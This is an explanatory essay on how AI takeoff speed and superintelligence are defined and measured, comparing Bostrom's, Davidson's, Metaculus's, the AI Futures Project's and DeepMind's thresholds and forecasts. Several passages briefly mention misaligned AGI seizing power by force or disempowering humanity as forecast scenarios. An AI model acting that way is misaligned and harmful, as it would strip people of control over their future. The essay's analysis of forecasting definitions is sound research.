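# Defining AI takeoff speed and superintelligence by real-world outcomes

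## What takeoff speed measures

*Takeoff* is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability, or a modest influence on the world, to far beyond that. *Takeoff speed* is how quickly this happens. It usually matters to people because a slow takeoff would give them time to notice problems and respond, while a fast one might not.

The classic definition of takeoff speed is a length of clock time. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) asked how long it would take, once a machine matched people in general reasoning, for some machine to become radically superintelligent. Bostrom drew the ability of the best AI system as a curve rising over time and crossing horizontal lines that mark levels of ability. Takeoff begins at the "human baseline", the ability of a representative adult with the information and technical aids available in developed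 countries. The "civilization baseline", the combined intellectual ability of all humanity, is higher. Takeoff ends at "strong superintelligence", a level "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". Bostrom fixed the baselines at their 2014 levels so that they would not move if people became more capable.

Bostrom distinguished three speeds. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough to test one approach after another, train new experts and negotiate treaties. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, so people would have to rely largely on the institutions and security systems they already had. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, so its outcome depends on how people prepared beforehand. The boundaries are loose (a takeoff of several weeks falls between fast and moderate), and they are based on the pace of human institutions rather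 than on properties of the machines. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable, though he granted that the faster kinds have no precedent. The Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries, and the Agricultural Revolution took longer.

### Start, end, clock and quantity

A definition of takeoff speed like Bostrom's has four parts: a starting event, an ending event, a way of measuring the time between them, and a quantity to track. Bostrom measures the calendar time from the human baseline to strong superintelligence, and the quantity he tracks is the intelligence of the most capable system. Changing any of these parts can change the takeoff speed assigned to the same future.

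Writers have varied all four. Matthew Barnett compiled *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of about a dozen entries, after finding that people who argued for "slow" or "fast" takeoff often meant something unexpected by those words.

The choice of endpoints alone can change which period of history counts as takeoff. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 study for the funder Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy), measured takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%, weighting each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. That interval ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. Davidson chose it because he thought the larger disagreement was about the passage from AI that is below human level but already hugely consequential to AI at human level. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*,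 reported that Davidson predicted this passage would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after it.

Bostrom also placed a landmark partway along the curve that is defined by what drives improvement rather than by a level of intelligence. He called it the "crossover", the point after which the system's own actions mainly drive its further improvement. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, illustrates how far an ordinary project is from this point. If Google made its search 10% faster, and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05% of its work time and make its next improvement about 1.0005 times as fast.

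Definitions of takeoff speed also differ in how they measure time. Barnett records the objection that calendar time might be a worse measure than the work people need to do to align AI systems, meaning to make them act as intended, though that is harder to measure. Another entry in the catalogue, from Tobias Baumann, allows for "economic time", which adjusts for the rate of economic growth, and "political time", which adjusts for the rate of social change. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), which accompanies a scenario of rapid AI progress, expresses the distance between milestones as the time people alone would need to get from one to the next, and then estimates how much AI would speed up the work. To take invented numbers, if people alone would need ten years and AI made the work twenty times faster throughout, people would have six calendar months to react before the next milestone.

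The hardest part of defining takeoff speed is choosing what to measure. Bostrom expressed the rate of change in intelligence as "optimization power" (design effort, weighted by its quality) divided by "recalcitrance" (the system's resistance to improvement). He concedes that the equation is "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to quantify its terms. Other writers avoid this problem by measuring something other than intelligence. Baumann proposed the share of world economic activity that comes from autonomous AI systems, partly because AI will probably surpass people in some domains long before others, which leaves no single moment of human-level AI from which to measure takeoff. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses world output, and Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* (2026), prefers outcomes in the external world, such as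 the rate of progress in physical technology.

### Timelines and continuity

Takeoff speed is different from *timelines*, the usual name for forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. People often confuse the two, which Bostrom warned against. Someone could expect a very long wait for human-level AI, or have no opinion about the wait, and still believe that progress from there to superintelligence would be very quick. Conversely, Cotra suspects that many people who are not especially worried about human extinction now expect AGI very soon but expect it to take a very long time to transform the world.

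The answers to the two questions probably depend on each other, though the direction is not obvious. In the full *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), Davidson holds fixed the amount of training that AGI requires. On that assumption, a faster takeoff goes with a later arrival, because the weaker systems that come first do less to speed up AI development. Cotra, by contrast, expects a slower takeoff to go with a longer wait for AI that fully automates science. Both could be right, because Cotra does not seem to hold the difficulty of the goal constant. If AI progress is hard in general, it will be slow both before and after the milestone.

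Continuity is also a separate matter. Barnett calls a takeoff continuous if AI develops roughly as extrapolating past progress would have suggested. Alexander had earlier used "slow takeoff" for something like this, but came to agree with Davidson that the name is misleading. Alexander pointed out that something continuous can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

In Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Davidson described how AI progress could be fast without a break in the trend. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just finished training can run many copies on the same chips. Davidson estimated that training GPT-4 took about 3 × 10^25 arithmetic operations over four months, or 3 × 10^18 per second. Producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes about 10^12 operations, so the same chips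 could produce about three million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 tasks at ten tokens a second each. If the next generation has ten times the parameters and ten times the training data, training it takes a hundred times as much computing power but running it takes only ten times as much, so the number of parallel tasks grows tenfold. After two such generations, it reaches tens of millions. If each copy worked as well as an average OpenAI researcher, the company's research staff would grow from hundreds to tens of millions, a factor of about 100,000. Davidson guessed that AI would then need less than a year to go from expert level in AI research to being able to overthrow humanity.

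This arithmetic counts little besides workers. Chips running tens of millions of researchers cannot also run those researchers' experiments. A RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describes a school of thought in which shortages of hardware, data or theoretical insight could delay superintelligence until a decade or more after AI fully automates research. Davidson was also far from certain. Assuming continuous progress, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives about a 15% chance that going from 20% to 100% of tasks takes less than one year, and about a 60% chance that it takes less than five. But the objection concerns how steep the curve will be, and gives no reason to think that a smooth curve must be shallow.

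The mathematical shape of the growth curve also doesn't determine how fast takeoff is. An AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, associates fast takeoff with superexponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. But superexponential growth can stay slow for decades before it speeds up, and exponential growth is fast if the quantity doubles every week.

A single duration also doesn't show when progress speeds up during a takeoff. Bostrom imagined two projects that each need a year to get from the human baseline to strong superintelligence, with one starting six months ahead of the other. Each takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to finish, so the leader finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom thought this could give the leader a decisive advantage, even though a takeoff lasting a year counts as only moderate in speed.

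### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson's report distinguishes two kinds of takeoff. *Capability takeoff* is how quickly AI's abilities improve as AI systems collectively approach and surpass human intelligence. *Impact takeoff* is how quickly AI goes from having a significant effect on the world to having a transformative one. For the economy, Davidson took "significant" to mean adding about $5 trillion a year to world output, and "transformative" to mean a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, for instance through a roughly tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth.

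Davidson's interval from 20% to 100% of tasks measures capability, even though the tasks are weighted by wages. It concerns AI that *could* readily automate the tasks, whether or not anyone uses it to do so. "Readily" means that the necessary engineering and workflow changes would be profitable, and that organisations could make them within a year if they prioritised them.

AI's capability can grow faster than its impact. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in a few months, but regulation, safety concerns and other bottlenecks meant it took several decades to spread through most of the economy, capability takeoff would be fast and impact takeoff slow. Electricity is a partial precedent. Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that productivity gains across American manufacturing lagged the first adoption of electric power by two to four decades. They doubt that AI will have the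 same lag, because software spreads almost instantly and a capable enough system might help with its own deployment.

AI's impact can also grow faster than its capabilities. If each generation of AI is adopted with less delay than the last, the effects of many years of laboratory progress arrive close together. In Davidson's extreme case, AI may improve gradually for many years while regulation prevents almost any economic effect, until a misaligned AGI suddenly takes power by force.

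Some disputes about AI's future reflect this distinction. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, both of whom may be correct. Davidson thought impact takeoff was probably the more important of the two, and the harder to forecast because more factors influence it.

### Whether impact belongs in the definition

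Gopal Sarma, lead author of the RAND report, used a stricter definition nine years earlier. In *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017), Sarma argued that takeoff speed refers to how fast the AI systems' intelligence changes, not to the changes people perceive around them. Sarma blamed the metaphor of an "intelligence explosion" for confusing the two, because it makes people picture sudden upheaval. Sarma reasoned that more intelligent systems would also act with more information, insight and skill, and concluded that if their designers had got their goals right, a "hard" takeoff of minutes to days would disrupt the world less than a "soft" one lasting months or years.

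On this view, Christiano's, Baumann's and Cotra's definitions measure something other than takeoff, and "impact takeoff" is a contradiction in terms. The restriction has some merit. If fast takeoff means upheaval by definition, we can't use the term to ask the useful question of whether fast improvement in AI would cause upheaval.

Separating takeoff speed from the speed of change in the world has a serious drawback, though, because it leaves only a rate of change in intelligence, which has no agreed unit. Sarma's paper also says that the distinction between hard and soft takeoff matters because a soft one may leave room for people to intervene if the first systems have design flaws, but its argument that a hard takeoff would be gentler assumes that the systems have no such flaws. If they do, people will want to know how fast the world is changing and how long they have to intervene. The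 2026 report makes a milder version of the separation, treating takeoff mainly as growth in capability and covering the speed of economic change separately, under "diffusion".

### Three tests for a definition

A good definition of takeoff speed should use events that an outsider can observe and terms fixed in advance, and it should track what people want to know.

Capability definitions are difficult to apply because capabilities are hard to observe. Davidson admits that the capability quantities in the report are mostly not straightforward to measure, at least for now. A company might also make rapid gains internally before it releases anything, and Sarma and colleagues note that outsiders would then see little until the company deployed.

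One reason to fix terms in advance is to keep the standard from drifting as the world changes, as Bostrom's 2014 baseline and Davidson's 2020 wages both do. "Vastly greater" sets no fixed threshold, so two people could watch the same system and disagree indefinitely about whether it had passed. Forecasting platforms have to write concrete, verifiable criteria for settling a question, and Sarma and colleagues point out that these criteria narrow the target. A narrower target is easier to hit, which probably makes the platforms' forecasts of AGI earlier than they would be under a broader definition.

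Different people want to know different things about takeoff speed. Davidson lists several reasons to care about it, including how much warning people would get before the point of no return, how long they could do alignment work on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and how concentrated power would become. Economic statistics are easy to observe but may not show a change until long after dangerous capabilities exist. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend that safety and security measures respond to capabilities, while labour and education policy can respond to economic changes.

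## Where the interval starts: human-level AI

Takeoff has no clear starting date because AI systems improve faster at some tasks than at others. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), lists recent work by AI systems, including a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. The report still doesn't count current models as AGI because they are not general enough. It concludes that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks.

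The date of "human-level AI" therefore depends on how someone combines many separate abilities into one judgment. If a system has to match people at every task, its weakest ability sets the date, and by then it may be far better than people at most other tasks. If it only has to match people at most tasks, the date comes earlier, perhaps by years. But the system might still be unable to do something important, such as manage a long project, and takeoff may not get far until it can.

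In *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, Baumann argues that no moment will properly count as "human-level". AI differs from human minds in its mix of strengths and weaknesses, speed, reliability, communication bandwidth and ease of copying. When Baumann wrote, machines were superhuman at chess and Go but lacked common sense. By the time an AI system can at least match people at every intellectual task, it will vastly surpass them in most domains and will merely have fixed its worst weakness. Baumann concludes that this moment marks the end of the transition to powerful AI rather than its beginning.

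The argument would fail if AI's profile of abilities came to resemble ours, as Baumann says. That hasn't happened so far. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores AI systems on the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. According to the summary in Aguilera Briones's *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the systems did well on tasks that relied on knowledge and very badly at storing long-term memories.

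If Baumann is right, a strict definition of human-level AI makes takeoff look fast almost automatically, because an AI that meets the definition is already most of the way to superintelligence.

### Four starting lines in use

The forecasting platform Metaculus hosts a long-running question about "weak AGI". Its author, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set four tests for a single, unified system, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person. The system must:

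- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, of the type that would win a contest award called the Loebner Silver Prize;
- do well on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to in sentences where only common sense settles it;
- score at the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions exam, using images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
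- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The people who settle Metaculus questions could tell mostly from public results when a system had reached this threshold. The tests are concrete but imperfect. A judge can often identify a chatbot by asking it to break its provider's rules, and companies seldom disclose enough about their training data for anyone to count the SAT exams in it.

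In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four tests as met, all but the Atari game, crediting GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT (Blockchain.News, *Metacalculus Bet Update*, 2026). A later model could probably match all three results, but the question requires a single system that passes all four tests. In July 2026 the question was still open, with a median forecast of September 2027. By this standard, an AI system could do research mathematics and still fall short of "weak" AGI because nobody had shown that it could learn the Atari game quickly enough.

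Google DeepMind's report, by Genewein and colleagues, uses a broader definition: a system is AGI if it performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They compare it with today's humans because better tools and education make people more capable, which would otherwise keep raising the threshold. They deliberately leave the threshold loose because they study the route from AGI to superintelligence and only need the two to be far apart. That is reasonable for their purpose, but nobody could say exactly when a system had crossed the threshold without first agreeing on a list of tasks and on how many of them count as "most".

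Aguilera Briones calls such gaps hidden parameters: which humans, at which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. *A Definition of AGI* compares AI with a "well-educated adult" instead of DeepMind's median human, and scores it from 0% to 100%. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check, under several families of definition, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on psychological testing, levels of ability, or how efficiently a system learns new skills did not, and economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

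Newer evidence has not ended this kind of dispute, since people can agree on a test result and still disagree about whether it shows AGI. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took ARC-AGI-3, a test that places AI systems in unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its score as 62.7% with the standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that preserved more of its reasoning between steps. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person tested. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* (2026) declared that Astra met the definition of AGI the consultancy had published 13 months earlier. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the result impressive but no proof of AGI, and expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real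 world.

The *Automated Coder* is narrower. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as an AI that can fully automate the coding work of a company trying to build AGI. Uneven abilities matter less here, because the system can be poor at other things and still qualify. The company could best judge whether an AI qualifies, by checking whether its projects would go just as well without human programmers. Outsiders would depend on what the company disclosed. Counting its programmers wouldn't be enough, since it might keep them on to supervise the AI.

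The project's forecasters don't have a direct test for this milestone either. They extrapolate a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, and then guess what length would correspond to an Automated Coder.

The same project defines *top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI) as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To confirm that an AI meets this definition, someone would have to assemble leading experts from a very wide range of fields and get them to agree on fair comparisons. People could also argue about which exceptions "virtually all" allows. The project says its own model treats the step from skill at AI research to general ability very roughly.

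TED-AI is human-level in the sense that it matches the best humans, so the interval could start there, but TED-AI can also mark the end. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project describes a takeoff period that runs from the Automated Coder to TED-AI and lasts 1.5 years at full speed. Gan therefore models AI capability as an index that is 0 at the Automated Coder and 1 at TED-AI.

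### One trajectory, several takeoffs

A low bar for human-level AI starts the interval earlier, so takeoff looks longer than it would with a strict one. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, thinks that people often weaken the definition of AGI. Those who expect AGI within a year or two are especially likely to be forecasting a milder version of it, which inflates their estimates of the time from AGI to radical superintelligence. Part of that time is spent reaching a more demanding kind of AGI.

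The dates below are invented, and describe a single future.

| Event | Date | Time until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| A system passes the weak AGI tests | January 2030 | 5 years |
| AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | January 2031 | 4 years |
| AI matches the median human on most cognitive tasks | January 2032 | 3 years |
| Automated Coder | July 2032 | 2.5 years |
| AI could readily automate 100% of cognitive tasks | January 2034 | 1 year |
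| TED-AI | July 2034 | 6 months |
| Superintelligence | January 2035 | – |

People who expect the same systems on the same days will report different takeoff lengths if they measure different intervals. Someone who starts at weak AGI will report five years, and someone who starts at TED-AI will report six months. With that same forecast, Davidson's interval, from 20% to 100% of tasks, lasts three years, and the interval in Gan's paper lasts two years.

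Forecasters can also seem to agree when they don't. Suppose two forecasters both say that takeoff will last three years. One counts from weak AGI, expected in January 2030, and so expects superintelligence in January 2033. The other counts from TED-AI, expected in July 2034, and so expects superintelligence in July 2037. Their forecasts would be clearer if they gave a date for each event as well as a length.

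Cotra thinks the disagreement is only partly about definitions. Some people expect AI that automates science to change the world very little, while others expect upheaval within months, and no choice of starting point will reconcile them.

### Davidson's start below human level

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy measures takeoff from when AI could perform 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could perform 100%, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. This starting point doesn't require identifying when AI reaches human level.

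In this report, a cognitive task is any part of someone's work that the human brain does or that a person could in principle do remotely. A plumber's cognitive tasks include interpreting what the problem looks and sounds like, choosing a plan and deciding what to do at each moment, but not the purely physical part of the job.

AI can "readily automate" a task only if there is also enough computing power to run copies in place of everyone who does it now. The definition allows organisations up to a year to adapt but doesn't require them to do so. AI could therefore start the interval even if businesses ignored it for a decade, but not if it became useful only after firms had spent ten years reorganising around it.

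The tasks are weighted by economic value because a bare count would mean little when the same job can be divided into five tasks or fifty. The weighting also lets us convert the percentage into a rough dollar value. The world economy produced about $100 trillion a year and paid about half of that to workers, so automating 20% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year. If the weights used current values instead of 2020 ones, a task could lose weight simply because AI had made it cheap.

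Davidson started the interval below human level partly because a fast takeoff seemed most likely to begin there. AI that could add trillions of dollars to the economy would attract much more investment and speed up AI research, so progress could accelerate well before AI matched people at everything. Davidson also thought that by the time AI could do 100% of tasks, it could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it "wanted to", so an interval starting at that point would leave out the period in which people might still prepare.

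Davidson describes the choice of 20% as fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, might be enough to reach 5%, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.

### The estimates and what happened to them

To estimate how long this interval would last, Davidson asked how much harder it is to build AI that can do all the tasks than AI that can do a fifth of them. Davidson measured the difficulty in *effective compute*, the computing power used in training multiplied by the quality of the software. Davidson's best guess was that the stronger AI would need 10,000 times as much, though anything from 10 to 100 million times seemed plausible.

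The evidence for that number was weak and inconsistent. The relationship between brain size and IQ in people suggested a gap of about 100 times. The training run for the language model GPT-3 was about 300 times as large as the one for GPT-2. Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, which suggests a gap of about 100,000 times.

Davidson then estimated how quickly effective compute would grow. A simple calculation, which assumed no help from AI, gave average growth of about threefold a year. At that rate, crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take about eight years. A more careful model with extra bottlenecks gave 12 years, and adding AI's own contribution to research and the economy reduced this to about five.

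A toy calculation in the report shows how much AI's contribution can shorten takeoff. Suppose people still have to do a fraction *x* of research tasks, and progress is 1/*x* times as fast as it would be without AI. At the start of takeoff *x* is 0.8, and at the end it is 0. Without the speed-up, going from 0.8 to 0 takes 0.8 units of time. With it, each small step takes only *x* times as long, and the steps add up to 0.8²/2, or 0.32 units. Takeoff is then 2.5 times as fast, so one that would have taken 12 years takes about five.

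Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with varied inputs. Among those that reached full automation by 2100, the median takeoff took 2.9 years, with a 10th percentile of 0.8 years and a 90th percentile of 12.5. In his personal estimates, Davidson allowed for sudden jumps in capability and for delays that the model left out. These estimates had a similar median of three years but a wider spread, from 0.3 years at the 10th percentile to 20 at the 90th.

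Davidson's personal median rose to five years when the starting point was based on AI research instead of the general economy. AI would probably automate much of AI research before it could do 20% of the work in the whole economy, so a starting point based on the economy would come later, when research was already moving faster.

These estimates date from 2023. With Davidson's chosen settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. The AI Futures Project reported in December 2025 that computing power and algorithms had since improved faster than Davidson expected. With newer data, the model's median dates for AGI fall in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

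That revision concerns when AGI arrives, but faster growth should shorten the interval too. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate AI would cross Davidson's gap in four years instead of eight, before counting any help from AI. This comparison probably overstates the difference, because recent growth relies on rapidly rising investment, while Davidson's average allowed for a slowdown once companies could no longer keep increasing the share of the world's chips used in a single training run. The size of the gap is also a guess.

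### Does the weighting escape capability thresholds?

Davidson's definition mostly replaces one large capability threshold with many small ones. Someone still has to judge for each task whether AI could do it as well as a human professional. Davidson also concedes that the economy has no fixed set of tasks, since new ones appear over time and AI will help create them.

AI revenue doesn't solve the measurement problem, because it depends on how much people use AI and what they pay for it, while Davidson's line depends on what AI could do if organisations made the effort. The AI Futures Project put the revenue of the leading AI companies at roughly $20 billion a year in late 2025, about 0.2% of the $10 trillion that corresponds to 20% of tasks, but that gap doesn't show how far AI is from the line.

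The weighting handles uneven abilities much better. A system that is excellent at programming but very poor at running a long project gets partial credit, and nobody has to decide whether it is "human-level" overall. This advantage disappears at the other end of the interval, where the requirement of 100% means takeoff isn't complete until AI can do the last task. By then, AI may be far above people at nearly all the others, as Baumann warned.

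Baumann suggested measuring how long autonomous AI systems take to go from 10% to 90% of the world economy. This measure doesn't depend on AI automating the last few tasks, and it is based on real economic activity, although it may be hard to separate AI's contribution from that of the people working alongside it. It would also miss very capable AI that nobody deployed. For that case, Baumann proposed measuring the share of the economy that AI could take over if deployed. This is close to Davidson's measure, and again requires judging what AI could do.

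Davidson also presented the simulations by counting back from full automation. The median time for AI software to double in quality was 2.9 years when full automation was ten years away, 2.4 years when it was five years away, 1.2 years when it was two years away and 0.2 years when it was one year away. These figures show progress accelerating without defining when takeoff began, but they still rely on a clear definition of full automation.

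## Defining superintelligence by comparison with people

Most definitions of superintelligence describe it as AI that outperforms humans. To apply such a definition, you have to know which people to compare the AI with, what tools those people have, which tasks count and how large the margin must be. The common definitions all leave at least one of these open, so two people can agree about when takeoff starts and still disagree by years about when it ends.

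### "Greatly exceeds"

The best-known definition, from Bostrom, describes a superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". This rules out calculators and chess programs, which are far better than people at only one thing. It is much less helpful for deciding whether a general system qualifies as superintelligent.

Bostrom's definition uses the word "greatly" but gives no unit for the margin. If a doctor diagnoses a disease correctly 99% of the time and an AI does so 99.9% of the time, the AI makes a tenth as many mistakes but is right less than one percentage point more often, so whether it is greatly better depends on the measure. Nothing can greatly exceed people at a task they already do perfectly. For example, a superintelligence could only draw against a careful player at noughts and crosses. The AI Futures Project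 has tried to give the margin a unit, based on the distance between the best experts and ordinary professionals.

"Virtually all" doesn't specify which domains can be exceptions. If assessors listed 1,000 domains and agreed that 95% of them would be enough, an AI could fail at 50 and still qualify. Few people would object if those 50 were crafts and parlour games, but if they included running a company, winning strangers' trust and planning years ahead, the AI might change the world much less than the word "superintelligence" suggests. The percentage also depends on how the assessors divide the domains, since they could count medicine as one domain or as sixty.

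The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) defines artificial superintelligence as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones. Read literally, this would exclude an AI that could run the world economy and win any war, only because it was no funnier than a good comedian. MIRI presumably doesn't mean this, because such an AI would be just as dangerous as a funnier one.

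A Metaculus question about the time from weak AGI to superintelligence comes closer to a definition that people could check. It defines superintelligence as an AI that can do any task humans could do in 2021, and do it at least as well as the best humans in each field. This specifies whom to compare the AI with, and it avoids the problem with "greatly" because the AI only has to match them. An assessor could pick a task, find the best performers and hold a contest.

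The assessor would still not know when to stop, because "any task" covers an endless list and one failure would be enough for a "no". The phrase also seems to include physical work such as surgery and roof repair, so a system might not count as superintelligent until good robots existed. The date clearly limits the tasks to those that people could do in 2021, but it is less clear whether the "best humans" are those of 2021 or those alive when someone settles the question, who may have much better tools.

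The Metaculus bar requires no margin, so it is close to TED-AI, the AI Futures Project's milestone for matching top experts. Some people count AI at that level as superintelligence. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), for example, explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* why he now expects "superintelligence by 2030", and he describes the arrival of AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Genewein and colleagues concede that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but they place it between AGI and what they mean by the term.

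### Tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology

Better tools make people more capable, so each advance in AI that people can use also raises the standard that AI has to beat. A mathematician with a good AI assistant, for example, can prove things they could not have proved alone. Genewein and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which people may use any technology they can get. People could then match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task, so no AI could ever count as superhuman by that standard.

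The problem affects every definition that compares AI with "humans" without specifying a date, including Bostrom's and MIRI's. Bostrom fixed the baselines in his takeoff diagram at their 2014 levels, but his general definition of superintelligence doesn't include a year.

The DeepMind researchers compare AI with an imaginary group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. The group works on a single problem for ten years, using the technology, education, textbooks and other products of culture available in 2010. They define a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms such groups on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity, and also finishes sooner, "say by a factor of 10 or more". If the group had 30,000 members, the AI would have to improve on 300,000 person-years of work in about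 one year.

The group starts with the technology of 2010 because, according to Genewein and colleagues, ten years would then not be enough for it to build a superintelligence and hand the problem over to it. They don't argue for this at length, but history gives it some support. The real AI field had the same starting point, and by 2020 it had produced GPT-3, which was nowhere near superintelligent. A larger and better coordinated effort might have got further, but probably not to superintelligence. An earlier date would also have worked, though it would have set a somewhat lower bar. A later date would be risky, because experts who started with the technology of 2026 might well build a superintelligence within ten years.

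The definition compares AI with a group of people rather than with the best individual, partly to avoid having to say what counts as one AI. A superintelligence might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and people could reasonably object that comparing them all with one scientist is unfair. Using a group makes the standard high enough that this objection no longer matters much.

A large group can do worse than an individual at some tasks. Thousands of chess players voting on each move might well lose to the world champion, and a committee of novelists would probably write a bad novel. Genewein and colleagues allow for this in a footnote, which defines the performance of a "collective" as the best that a large, well-coordinated group could achieve by recruiting from the entire human population, whether through its most talented member or through a team of the ideal size. The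 bar for any task is therefore at least as high as the best individual's performance.

But nobody can assemble this group. Assuming a salary of $150,000 a year, employing 30,000 experts for ten years would cost $45 billion for a single task, and the AI being tested would be long out of date by the time they finished. Even with enough money, the experts couldn't forget what they have learned since 2010.

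Assessors would have to estimate what the group would have achieved, which is easiest when a real research community has long worked on the same problem. One recent AI achievement that Genewein and colleagues list is a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. When AI settles a question that specialists had tried and failed to settle, it has outperformed the actual field on that question. But the actual field was smaller and less coordinated than the imaginary group, and people hear more about the problems AI solves than about the ones it doesn't. Most tasks have no such record to consult. For example, no group of 30,000 experts has spent ten years working out how best to run one particular school.

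The researchers offer these numbers only to give their definition "a bit more flavor", so it would be unfair to treat them as a testing protocol. But the numbers do show how much a definition has to specify to set a fixed threshold.

### Human obsolescence

Genewein and colleagues also consider an alternative, which they call the "human obsolescence" definition. Under it, an AI is superintelligent if it performs virtually identically across the board whether it works alone or with a large group of people, because people then have nothing left to add. This definition does not rely on imaginary experts or a date.

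This definition accounts for a moving baseline. Better tools may make people more capable, but the test is always whether current people, with current tools, can improve on what the AI does alone. An AI that meets the definition is also at least as good as those people. They could always ignore the AI and do the work themselves, so if the joint team does no better than the AI alone, people working without the AI can't do better either.

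It is also easier to test, at least for short tasks. An assessor could give the same problems to an AI and to a mixed team and compare the results. Something like this has already happened in one domain, chess. Teams of a person and a program could once beat programs playing alone, but modern programs are so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing.

The DeepMind researchers reject the definition partly because it sets a higher bar than theirs. The bar could be much higher, since people might go on using AI to extend their own abilities long after AI had surpassed groups of unaided experts. An AI that could do in a year what a large research field would do in ten would meet their definition, but it would fail this one if it still did slightly better when people checked its assumptions.

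Their other reason is that the name could mislead readers into thinking that a powerful AI would make people obsolete. Even if people could no longer contribute any cognitive work to a powerful AI, someone would still have to use it to produce things that people find useful and worthwhile.

The first reason seems stronger than the second, which is mostly an objection to the word "obsolescence" and would disappear with a different word. But the second does raise a real difficulty with testing. People may add nothing to an AI's work on a mathematics problem, but planning a city or writing a constitution partly involves finding out what people want, and they may always be able to help with that. An AI could then be vastly more capable than humanity and still never meet the definition, because it would fail the "virtually identically" condition on every task of this kind.

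### One person or all of humanity

Bostrom used both kinds of comparison. His general definition mentions only "humans", which most readers take to mean individuals, but the takeoff in his diagram ends at strong superintelligence, far above the combined intellectual ability of humanity. The second is a much higher standard. An AI could be better than any chip designer and still be outperformed by a company that employs ten thousand of them, because no individual can do as much work or know as much as the whole company.

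It is uncertain how long AI would take to get from one bar to the other. The owners of an AI that matched the best expert in every field could soon run thousands of copies of it. Genewein and colleagues point out that copies can share memories and lessons directly, while people have to explain things to each other slowly. If the copies cooperated well, the system might overtake large organisations within weeks. But the owners might not have enough computing power for that many copies, and identical copies would tend to have the same blind spots. A forecaster who thinks running more copies would easily make the system more capable can treat AI as reaching both bars at nearly the same time, while one who doesn't may expect a gap of a decade.

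People who write about AI risk disagree about which of these systems to call superintelligent. Some want to reserve the word "superintelligence" for AI that is in a different category from people altogether. They complain that people have begun to use it for systems that are superb at some tasks, such as coding, but unreliable at others, and they suspect that marketing is partly to blame. They have a point that the usage has changed, since neither Bostrom's definition nor MIRI's would cover such a system.

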